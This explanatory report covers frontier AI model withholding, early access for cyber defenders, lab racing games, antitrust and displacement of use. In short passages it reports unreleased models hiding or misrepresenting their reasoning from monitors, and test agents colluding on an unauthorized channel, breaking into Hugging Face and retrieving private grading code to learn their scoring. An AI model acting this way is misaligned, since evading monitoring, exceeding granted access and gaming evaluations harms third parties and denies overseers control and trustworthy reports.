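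Differential access means giving defenders better access to a model than everyone else. If a model poses little risk, the developer can simply encourage defenders to use it. For a riskier model, it can check who users are and monitor what they do. For the most dangerous models, it can deny access to all but a few organizations. Stricter rules keep out more attackers but also more defenders. A small hospital, for example, may badly need the help but lack the staff to pass vetting or use the model safely.

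### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public to prevent hackers from misusing it. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google let a vetted group of cybersecurity experts use the model and voluntarily gave the US government early access. It planned to gather feedback from testers before a wider release.

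That release came 13 days later. *Gemini 4 Argon reaches Gemini app Pro and Ultra subscribers* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google opened the model to paying developers and to subscribers on plans starting at $19.99 a month. Security teams that want Argon without its cyber guardrails must still apply through Google's Fairwind Program.

*Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (Oberoi, 2026) relays Google's assurances that Argon refuses to write malicious code and that it asks for human approval when it meets an obstacle, rather than looking for an unsafe workaround. But when Google announced the restriction, it had already described Argon as designed to refuse help with cyberattacks. Neither Riley nor Oberoi explains what changed in those 13 days.

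### Models that may never be released

Anthropic and Google restricted Mythos Preview and Argon because outsiders might misuse them. By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were also worried about what their newest models might do on their own. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning from the researchers monitoring them or written a misleading version of it.

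These models are still available only inside the companies. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and its chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, but they are anonymous and describe a debate the companies have not settled.

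On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

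Outsiders can't check a result if the method is secret. But The Record reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, December 2026).

The companies gave no date for publishing their methods. Publication would be much safer once most organizations had moved to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027, but every bank, government and phone maker has to do the same work on its own systems. The methods may not stay secret that long. Two companies found the weaknesses independently, so a third could too, and it now knows from the announcement that there is something to look for.

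### A race to patch or exploit

Researchers who find a flaw in software often tell the maker first and publish the details about 90 days later. The delay gives the maker time to write a patch, but it only works if attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime, and AI makes it more likely that they will. Landolt and colleagues examine whether an AI developer can restore the defenders' head start by controlling when each side gets a new model.

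The developer moves first in the game. It can release the model to everyone at once, give it to defenders some weeks before attackers, or withhold it from both (an embargo). A defender and an attacker then race over one to three software flaws for 48 rounds, each representing a week.

Each week, each side can attempt one step. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually over nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week, doing less damage as more users install the patch. The attacker can also wait for the patch and locate the flaw by comparing the old software with the new.

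A better model raises the chance that each step succeeds. If a step has probability κ of succeeding each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance of finding a flaw at 0.31 for both sides. The defender's chances of writing and testing a patch are 0.31 and 0.37, and shipping always takes one week. The attacker's chance of writing an exploit is 0.26. The average times are therefore

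defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

The table applies the same formula to four situations with a single flaw. It leaves out the attacker's option of studying the patch. A side without Mythos Preview uses Claude Opus 4.6.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships patch | Attacker has exploit | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side (embargo) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
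| Both sides (public release) | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender only (early access) | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |
| Attacker only (leak or theft) | 13.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | Attacker, by 6.1 weeks |

An embargo leaves the attacker ahead because both sides still have the old model. A public release speeds up both, but it helps the attacker more. The defender gets ahead only with early access, and even then many users will not have installed the patch by the time the attacker is ready.

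Landolt and colleagues solve the full game by working backwards from the last week to find each side's best moves. When both sides upgrade together from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's payoff barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22, where one unit is the damage from a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw. The paper compares this to a Red Queen's race, in which both sides improve but neither gains an advantage.

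The paper attributes the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps, but its estimates suggest that this is only part of the explanation. With GPT-4o, the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks on average, while the attacker would need about 39 to write an exploit. The attacker doesn't move ahead until Claude Opus 4.5, after which both sides become much faster. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of writing an exploit rises more than sixfold, while the chances of writing and testing a patch roughly triple. If the next model improved patch testing more than exploit writing, a public release could help defenders.

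### How long to wait

For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the developer's best choice is to give defenders the model 24 weeks early. Compared with a public release, this raises the defender's payoff by 3.48 and cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Each week of delay lowers the developer's payoff by 0.05, or 1.20 over the 24 weeks. An embargo for all 48 weeks would lower it by 2.40 and give defenders no lead.

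The developer in this game counts all the damage to defenders as its own loss, but real developers bear only part of it. If the developer counted only a third of the defenders' gain, 24 weeks of early access would be worth 1.16 to it, slightly less than it would lose by delaying. It would then choose a shorter delay or none. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a developer's preferred delay may be too short for society.

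Anthropic's nine weeks of early access and Google's 13 days were both much shorter than 24 weeks. In the game, a defender can take only one step a week and needs at least four weeks to ship any patch, so two weeks of early access would end before the first patch was ready. Real security teams can move faster, and they kept some of their advantage because neither company gave the public the version without cyber safeguards. The game can't represent this lasting advantage because its attackers get either the whole AI model or nothing.

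### Estimates from a panel of language models

The game assumes that a patch takes nine weeks to reach all users, based on an industry report in which software companies took an average of about 63 days to fix a flaw. There is no public data on the cost of delay, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values. They chose 0.05 from the part of that range where a limited delay was best in an invented example. That choice could have favoured their conclusion, but for Mythos Preview some early access remained best at every value they examined.

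Landolt and colleagues estimated the chances of success at each step by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert received the same test results and model documentation, and estimated the weekly chances for five AI models. The researchers averaged the five answers. They then drew random values around those averages, with a wider spread where the experts disagreed more, and solved the game again 150 times for each new model. Early access was best in 80% to 95% of the draws.

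This test probably understates the uncertainty, because the five simulated experts all run on the same model and may share its mistakes, while five human experts would differ in training and experience. If GPT-5.1 overestimates how quickly AI can write an exploit, all five are likely to overestimate it too, and their agreement would make the estimate look reliable. The paper cites evidence that panels of language models can approach human accuracy in forecasting. But forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, and nobody has measured the weekly chances that this panel estimated. A panel of human specialists might disagree more, and comparing the estimates with real patching records would be better still.

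The basic case for early access depends little on the panel's estimates, because in this game giving the defender a better model and the attacker a worse one can't hurt the defender. The estimates do affect whether the benefit justifies a delay and how long the delay should be. The length is especially uncertain. The best delay for Mythos Preview falls from 24 weeks to 12 with one flaw instead of two, and Mozilla alone found 271 flaws.

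A more serious problem is the assumption that attackers can't get the model during the delay. More than 150 organizations had access to Mythos models through Project Glasswing, and an attacker needs only one careless employee or stolen password. The game also has a single defender who always gets the new model, whereas most organizations are outside the program. If access leaked, a hospital without Mythos Preview would face an attacker who had it, as in the last row of the table, and would be about six weeks behind, twice the gap under a public release. Attackers might also catch up by using an open-weight model of similar ability.

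A small leak may not cancel the whole benefit, because the attacker might discover it late or lose access quickly. Adding partners helps more defenders but also makes a leak more likely, so a developer has to weigh both effects when choosing the size of the program. The game doesn't cover that choice, only the length of the delay.

### Withheld models can still cause harm

Someone could steal a model's weights even if nobody outside the company can use the model. The longer the company withholds the model while continuing to improve it, the further ahead of public models a stolen copy would be, and the less prepared defenders would be for it.

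An intruder could also use the model without copying it, through an account stolen from an employee or partner. This does less damage than stealing the weights because the company can close the account once it notices. Until then, the intruder may have a version with fewer safeguards than the public one, because companies remove safeguards for trusted users.

The model can also cause harm while the company itself is using it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

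Mills lists the Hugging Face break-in among several safety incidents caused by unreleased models. Withholding these models prevented customers from misusing them, but it did not protect Hugging Face. The agents had enough access to reach other companies' systems, and OpenAI's controls did not stop them. OpenAI also reported that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026).

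An AI company's own agents may be given more authority than a customer's. A customer's agent might read that customer's email, while an agent that helps with AI research may need access to the code that trains the next model. Least-privilege access is therefore at least as important inside the company as outside it. Internal models also have fewer outside users who might notice and report a fault. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it is responsible for how it trains and uses its models as well as for releasing them.

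### Safety and commercial motives

Withholding a model can also be good for business, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to release advertises how capable it is. When Google restricted Argon, it also published a chart in which the model scored 77.9% on a software engineering test, ahead of 74.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The announcement came a day after the heads of Google and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, so showing caution may also have had political value.

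The danger can be real even if the developer welcomes the publicity. Outsiders confirmed some of what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview. Mozilla found its 271 flaws, and the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. The case for a safety motive is weaker for Argon, because a 13-day restriction is hard to distinguish from an ordinary staged launch.

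A shortage of computing power is another possible motive. Large models are expensive to run, and a company without enough chips might prefer to serve only a few organizations and attribute the limit to caution. Anthropic promised Glasswing partners up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. That usage would take up some of the company's computing power, though far less than a public release might.

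A shortage could explain why the public waited nine weeks for Fable 5, but not why Anthropic then kept Mythos 5 restricted. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model and have the same price, so they should cost about the same to serve. They differ mainly in their safeguards, which suggests that Anthropic was worried about misuse. The same reasoning applies to Google's decision to keep its guardrail-free version of Argon within the Fairwind Program.

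Developers may also want to keep their best model to themselves. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. At Google, Oberoi reports, using Argon in the company's coding tool increased the code submitted by AI agents by more than 35%, and engineers had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. A company that gains this much from internal use loses less by delaying a release, and may even prefer to delay if the model helps it stay ahead of rivals. But Anthropic gave Google, a direct competitor, early access to Mythos Preview, so keeping the model from rivals was probably not its main aim.

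Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety by releasing dangerous models. But if internal use is valuable enough, a company may profit more by keeping a dangerous model and using it heavily. Withholding a model is therefore weak evidence of a company's motives unless the company also limits its own use. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. That is better evidence of a safety motive than non-release, because Anthropic also had to wait for the model.

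## How competitors respond to one organization's restraint

When a developer delays a model, its rivals can use the time to get ahead, or they can slow down too because they have less to fear from waiting. Their response determines how much the delay reduces the overall risk.

Economists call two firms' choices strategic substitutes if one firm does more of something when the other does less, and strategic complements if the firms move in the same direction. The invented payoffs below show each pattern for two AI labs, A and B. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

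Strategic substitutes:

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If A slows down, B does better by going fast, earning 4 instead of 3. If A goes fast, B does better by slowing down, earning 2 instead of 1. This could describe a market in which one leader earns a lot, but two labs rushing at once would probably cause a disaster that ruins both.

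Strategic complements:

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A goes fast | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

With these payoffs, B matches A's pace. Both labs prefer to go slowly together, but neither wants to slow down alone.

### A race between three labs

Which pattern applies to AI developers depends on what they gain by finishing early and how much of the danger they share. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes both in a model of three labs. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, which makes its AI stronger. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering. A lab finishes when its AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

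A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize worth Π. Each lab also has a business worth B, whether or not it wins. In Gan's baseline, Π is three times B. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

A catastrophe at any of the labs, such as a loss of control over its AI, wipes out the prize and all three businesses. Faster research makes this more likely because it leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. Each lab maximizes

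e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

where H is the cumulative hazard from all three labs, so e^(−H) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. T is the number of months the lab takes to finish, r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month, and p is the lab's chance of winning the prize.

A rule that slowed all three labs equally would leave their chances of winning unchanged, so another month of delay would be worthwhile if it cut H by at least 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving the payoff later. A lab that decides alone counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and each month of delay also lowers its chance of winning. For that lab, another month is worthwhile only if it cuts H by about 0.083 on the same industry-wide scale, 33 times as much.

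Gan takes the number of companies, the 18-month race and the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs use 50% of their computing power for capability research, then sets the value of a head start so that 50% is their best choice. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how fast real labs race, only how they might respond if one of them slowed down.

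| | Research share of one lab | Research share of the other two | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| One lab holds back | 0.06% | 35% | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 0.06% | 6% |

The lab that holds back alone achieves 27% of the reduction achieved under the common rule. Most of that reduction comes from the lab's own restraint. By Gan's formulas, the probability would fall to about 61% even if the rivals stayed at 50%, so the rivals' slowing down lowers it by only about four more percentage points.

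### Why the rivals slow down

At a research share of 0.06%, the restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals and has roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. Each rival's chance rises from a third to almost a half. With only two serious contenders left, an extra month's lead adds more to a rival's chance of winning, which favors speed. But each rival's expected payoff also rises from 2B to about 2.5B, and a catastrophe would destroy it. In the baseline, the second effect is larger, so the rivals become more cautious.

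A smaller prize could reverse this. The same formulas imply that if the prize were worth less than B, the rivals would speed up when one lab nearly dropped out. For a small cut by one of N labs, Gan shows that rivals slow down only if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the ratio is below that. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is exactly the baseline ratio, so a very small cut gets no response. With four labs the threshold is 8. If the prize were worth twice B, a modest cut by one of three labs would make the others faster, while a near-total halt would make them slower. Nobody knows the real ratio, so the slowdown to 35% is weak evidence that actual competitors would follow a cautious lab.

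The benefit of restraint also depends on how dangerous the race is. A common rule reduces the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if that probability is 75% at full speed, but by 21 points if it is 25%. Labs in the model cannot change their research shares during the race, so the model does not cover the case where one lab slows down briefly to see whether others follow.

### Audits under the White House accord

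The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for each company to have internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

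Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much by going faster. Audits could make the race safer, though, if they led labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, a bigger reduction than one lab achieves by almost stopping. The labs would respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%, and without that response the probability would fall further. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%.

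Gan probably overstates how much the labs would speed up. A lab that spends 25% of its computing power on safety and 75% on capability research has none left to serve customers. The model leaves out revenue from customers, which a real lab needs to pay for its chips. Gan does not estimate how well the audits would work or whether they would increase safety research.

### What rivals learn from a warning

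When Anthropic announced in April that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview, it alerted defenders to a danger but also revealed to competitors how far it had got. Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a lab that finds evidence of a dangerous ability and can either publish a warning or stay silent. A warning makes the rival more worried about the danger, which is a reason not to rush. But the rival also infers that the lab may have made a major advance, which makes catching up more valuable.

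Labs with a large lead lose the most if a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. If rivals always sped up after a warning, so many of these labs would stay silent that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. Rivals therefore speed up after only some warnings.

Suppose that 60% of labs with such evidence have a large lead, and that a rival gains by speeding up only if it thinks the chance that the lab has a large lead is at least 50%. A warning is worth 2 to a lab before the cost of preparing it, and a rival's acceleration lowers a leading lab's payoff by 2 and any other lab's by 1. Ding's formulas then imply that rivals speed up after half of all warnings. If a government reward raises the value of a warning from 2 to 3, labs publish 50% more warnings, but rivals speed up after 75% of them, which a regulator who only counted warnings would miss.

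Ding shows that if a lab's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt the lab, voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall, even though some rivals speed up in response. Large outside rewards for warning can undo this reduction. Adding a confidential reporting channel can sharply reduce how often rivals speed up after a public warning.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's announcement had this effect. OpenAI expanded its own restricted-access program for cybersecurity soon afterwards, but that program had existed since February. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. In a clearer example from mathematics, OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

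### Restraint that rivals cannot see

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's, so they grow at α − β if both race. Two firms that start level with safety earn more by keeping pace with it than by racing only if racing carries a disaster hazard of at least

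(1 − g)(α − β)

For example, if racing would make profits grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half the top speed, the hazard has to be at least 5% a year. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, so harm to everyone else does not help justify a slower pace.

When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing can each be an equilibrium, as in the table of strategic complements, so a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high.

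Pacing becomes harder if firms can hide their progress until they deploy it, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. When a developer withholds its best model but keeps improving it internally, competitors can't tell from the lack of a release whether it has slowed down, so they have less reason to slow down themselves.

### A race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company competing against one other. Each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and immediately paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with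 a 20% chance of ending after each additional one. The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

A player who won or tied could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With the 90% maximum, two players who always chose unsafe development could each expect about 7 units from a nine-round race, compared with 59 if both always chose safe development, but players still often chose unsafe development.

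The main finding is that players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, but the evidence is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people play more safely when the maximum risk is 90% rather than 60%, and whether their general attitude to risk predicts their choices. Neither prediction held. The finding about falling behind came from a later exploratory analysis, and it is statistically significant only after accounting for each player's first choice (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 otherwise). It also applies only to rounds that followed a safe choice by both players. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

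The rival's previous move was a better predictor. Among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the rival had just made one. This pattern resembles strategic complements and suggests that one player's safe choice might encourage the other's. But a rival's last move partly reflects both players' earlier moves, so the analysis does not establish that it caused the player's next choice.

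The experiment gives some reason to expect people to match a competitor's risks, but no basis for estimating how often companies would. Participants could earn a bonus of at most £5, while executives have large investments at stake and answer to boards and regulators. Participants also saw exactly what their rival had just done, which AI developers often cannot. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the game had no shared catastrophe like the one in Gan's model. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment also cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

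### When a firm adopts AI at a loss

Firms that buy AI also watch their competitors. In Choi's model, the financial firm keeps its old system because it is worth 1.76 to the firm, while the frontier system is worth only 1.69. Choi notes that the model leaves out competition. Rivals with better access controls may be able to use the frontier system profitably and win customers from the firm. The firm could then adopt the system too, even though it would have been better off if nobody had.

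Let M be the profit the firm would lose to rivals by keeping the old system. The firm upgrades if

M > added security costs − added benefits

For the financial firm, the frontier system adds 2.73 in benefits and 2.80 in expected breach losses and defence spending, so M has to exceed only 0.07, about 4% of the old system's value. For Choi's hospital, the frontier system adds 0.875 in benefits and 1.5 in security costs, so M would have to exceed 0.625, or 56% of the old system's value. A bank that might lose a few borrowers to a faster competitor could easily cross its threshold, but a hospital probably would not, because few patients choose a hospital for its administrative software.

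Competition can also push firms into upgrading when none of them has good controls. Suppose two banks are identical to Choi's financial firm and each earns 1.76. If one upgrades alone, it takes 0.30 in profit from the other, so it earns 1.99 and its rival earns 1.46. The rival then upgrades too, because doing so raises its profit to 1.69. Both banks now earn 1.69, less than they started with, and each faces a larger expected breach loss.

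In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this kind of pressure to grow. They argue that AI agents are becoming much cheaper to run, while checking their work still takes scarce human time. Firms can then profit by deploying agents they have not properly checked and leaving others to bear much of the risk. This argument is theoretical, not a measurement of what firms do.

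The same pressure could eventually improve security, since the financial firm benefits more from better containment once it has upgraded. But the firm would have that incentive only after taking on the exposure. A sector-wide security standard could bring the improvement forward without putting any one bank at a disadvantage.

### Is racing forced?

The usual argument that competitors are forced to race treats their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this argument for countries competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. The outcome is worth 3 to each country if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, the outcome is worth 4 to that country and 0 to the other. Each country therefore does better by racing,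 whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute these payoffs. Because a race makes catastrophe more likely, they lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, since a country that falls behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it. So they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as when neither races.

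This weakens the case for racing but does not remove it. If its rival holds back, a country now gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing is still the better choice if there is any chance the rival will race, unless holding back makes that less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe it does, because a country that races convinces others that they must race too.

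With their payoffs, the effect would have to be fairly large. If the rival races with probability p when a country races and q when it does not, holding back is better only if

3 − 3q > 3 − 2p, or q < 2p/3

Restraint would have to cut the chance of the rival racing by more than a third. The exact fraction means little, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as a ranking, but it shows that their case depends on how strongly rivals respond to restraint.

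Another argument against racing is that a lead may not last. Abiri (2025) makes this argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* about countries that drop safety rules to get ahead, noting that the performance gap between US and Chinese AI systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If leads between companies are equally brief, finishing first is worth less. In Gan's model, halving how much a head start counts reduces the labs' research share from 50% to 8% and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Doubling it raises them to 95% and 81%. A developer therefore faces much less pressure to race if customers can easily switch to a better model later than if an early winner can lock them in.

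### Agreements to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would require. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

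Companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks on safety, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

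Some cooperation may be lawful without a waiver. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and work on industry standards. This test weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan would distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting research limits would be harmless. They would delay better products, and customers could reasonably object. The White House accord avoids this issue because it does not limit pace, although its signatories' regular meetings on safety standards may still raise antitrust concerns.

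A lab can avoid the legal problem by slowing down on its own, but in Gan's model that achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. A government could impose such a rule on every lab, while a waiver would only allow the labs to agree on one. Under an agreement, each lab could still improve its chances of winning by secretly speeding up while the others complied. The labs would need a way to check how much computing power each was using for capability research.

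## Where use moves when a system is withheld

Even if every leading lab slowed down and could prove it, people who wanted the delayed models could look elsewhere. Similarly, when a hospital blocks an AI tool, its staff can still use AI on their phones. Withholding a system reduces harm only if the harm avoided by preventing some use is greater than the harm added by moving other use elsewhere.

### When displacement cancels the benefit

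The displacement rate, D, is the share of withheld use that reappears on another system. The relative risk, R, is the expected harm from each use of the substitute divided by the expected harm from each use of the withheld system. If the withheld system would have caused harm H, the substitute causes D × R × H. Total harm therefore falls only if

D × R < 1

Suppose a hospital's staff use an AI tool for 1,000 tasks a month, and each task carries an expected loss of $1 from leaks and misuse. The hospital blocks the tool, and 40% of the tasks move to personal chatbot accounts that are three times as risky. The expected monthly loss rises from $1,000 to $1,200 (400 × $3), and the hospital also loses the AI's help on the other 600 tasks. When the substitute is three times as risky, blocking the tool reduces the expected loss only if less than a third of the use moves.

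R can also be below one. City of Hope replaced a commercial documentation tool with one it built and controlled, so moving all use to the replacement could still have made patients safer.

In Choi's model, work the firm keeps away from AI creates no AI risk, which amounts to assuming that D is zero. A hospital may make the same assumption because it can't see what staff do on their personal phones. It may also avoid some of the consequences of a leak, since investigators would find it harder to trace a leak from a physician's own account to the hospital's decision. Blocking the tool could then be rational for the hospital even if D × R were well above one.

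The calculation becomes misleading if the most dangerous users are also the most determined. Suppose 100 people use a model, of whom 95 each cause 1 unit of harm and five attackers each cause 21, for a total of 200. After the developer withdraws the model, all five attackers find a substitute but only 19 of the others do. The 24% of users who moved had caused 62% of the harm. If the substitute doubles the harm each of them does, total harm rises by 24%, whereas a calculation based on the number of users would give a fall of more than half. D should therefore measure the share of harm that moves, which is much harder to observe than the share of use.

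### Who finds a substitute first

Switching to another source also takes time, and some groups do it faster than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares how long withholding keeps a model's abilities from attackers and from defenders. A state agency or a large criminal group may be able to steal the weights, distill a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a similar foreign model. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually can't do most of these things.

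Let s be the speed of substitution, meaning the rate per year at which members of a group find an adequate substitute. If s stays constant, the average wait is 1/s years, and a share e^(−st) of the group still has no substitute after t years. The model also discounts the future at a rate r, so that a year without access matters less the later it comes. Adding up the discounted time without access gives

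∫ e^(−rt) × e^(−st) dt = 1/(r + s)

This is the expected discounted delay that withholding imposes on the group. The table uses Commey's illustrative values for sophisticated attackers and defenders, with r = 0.35. The last row is the limiting case of amateur attackers who never find a substitute.

| Group | Speed s | Average wait | Discounted delay | Still without access after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
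| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.77 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.95 years | 50% |
| Amateur attackers | 0 | No end | 2.86 years | 100% |

Withholding a model reduces defenders' access more than sophisticated attackers' access because defenders are slower to find a substitute. The result reverses if defenders are faster. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at a rate of 0.2. Releasing the model would then add about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders, measured a year later.

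Withholding a model can still be justified when it delays defenders longer than attackers, because the model may be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey gives a case in which attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much out of the model, so release still helps attackers slightly more than defenders. Amateurs matter too, because they get almost none of the benefit until the model is released. A developer therefore has a much stronger case for withholding if it fears thousands of people with little skill than if it fears intelligence agencies.

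### Restriction, early access or open release

Commey compares four policies by their total effect on society, including the benefits of wider use and the disadvantage of being unable to recall published weights. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Severe amateur misuse, and sophisticated attackers who find substitutes slowly | 18.3% |
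| Early access for defenders, then open weights | High misuse, but large gains from letting many defenders use the model eventually | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Moderate misuse, especially if sophisticated attackers find substitutes quickly | 43.6% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | Very little misuse | 6.8% |

These shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions and are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrows the ranges and in 32.3% when the ranges are wider. The amount of amateur misuse has a larger effect than the speed of sophisticated attackers. Controlled access is best in only 2.5% of combinations when amateur misuse is in the bottom quarter of its range, but in 38.2% when it is in the top quarter. With the slowest quarter of attackers the figure is 25.3%, and with the fastest it is 12.9%.

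Open release also does well partly because Commey assumes it brings the largest everyday benefits, such as privacy, competition and local control. When Commey raises those benefits from small to large, the share for controlled access drops from 31.5% to 6.5%. Someone who doubts these benefits should therefore favour restriction more often than the table shows.

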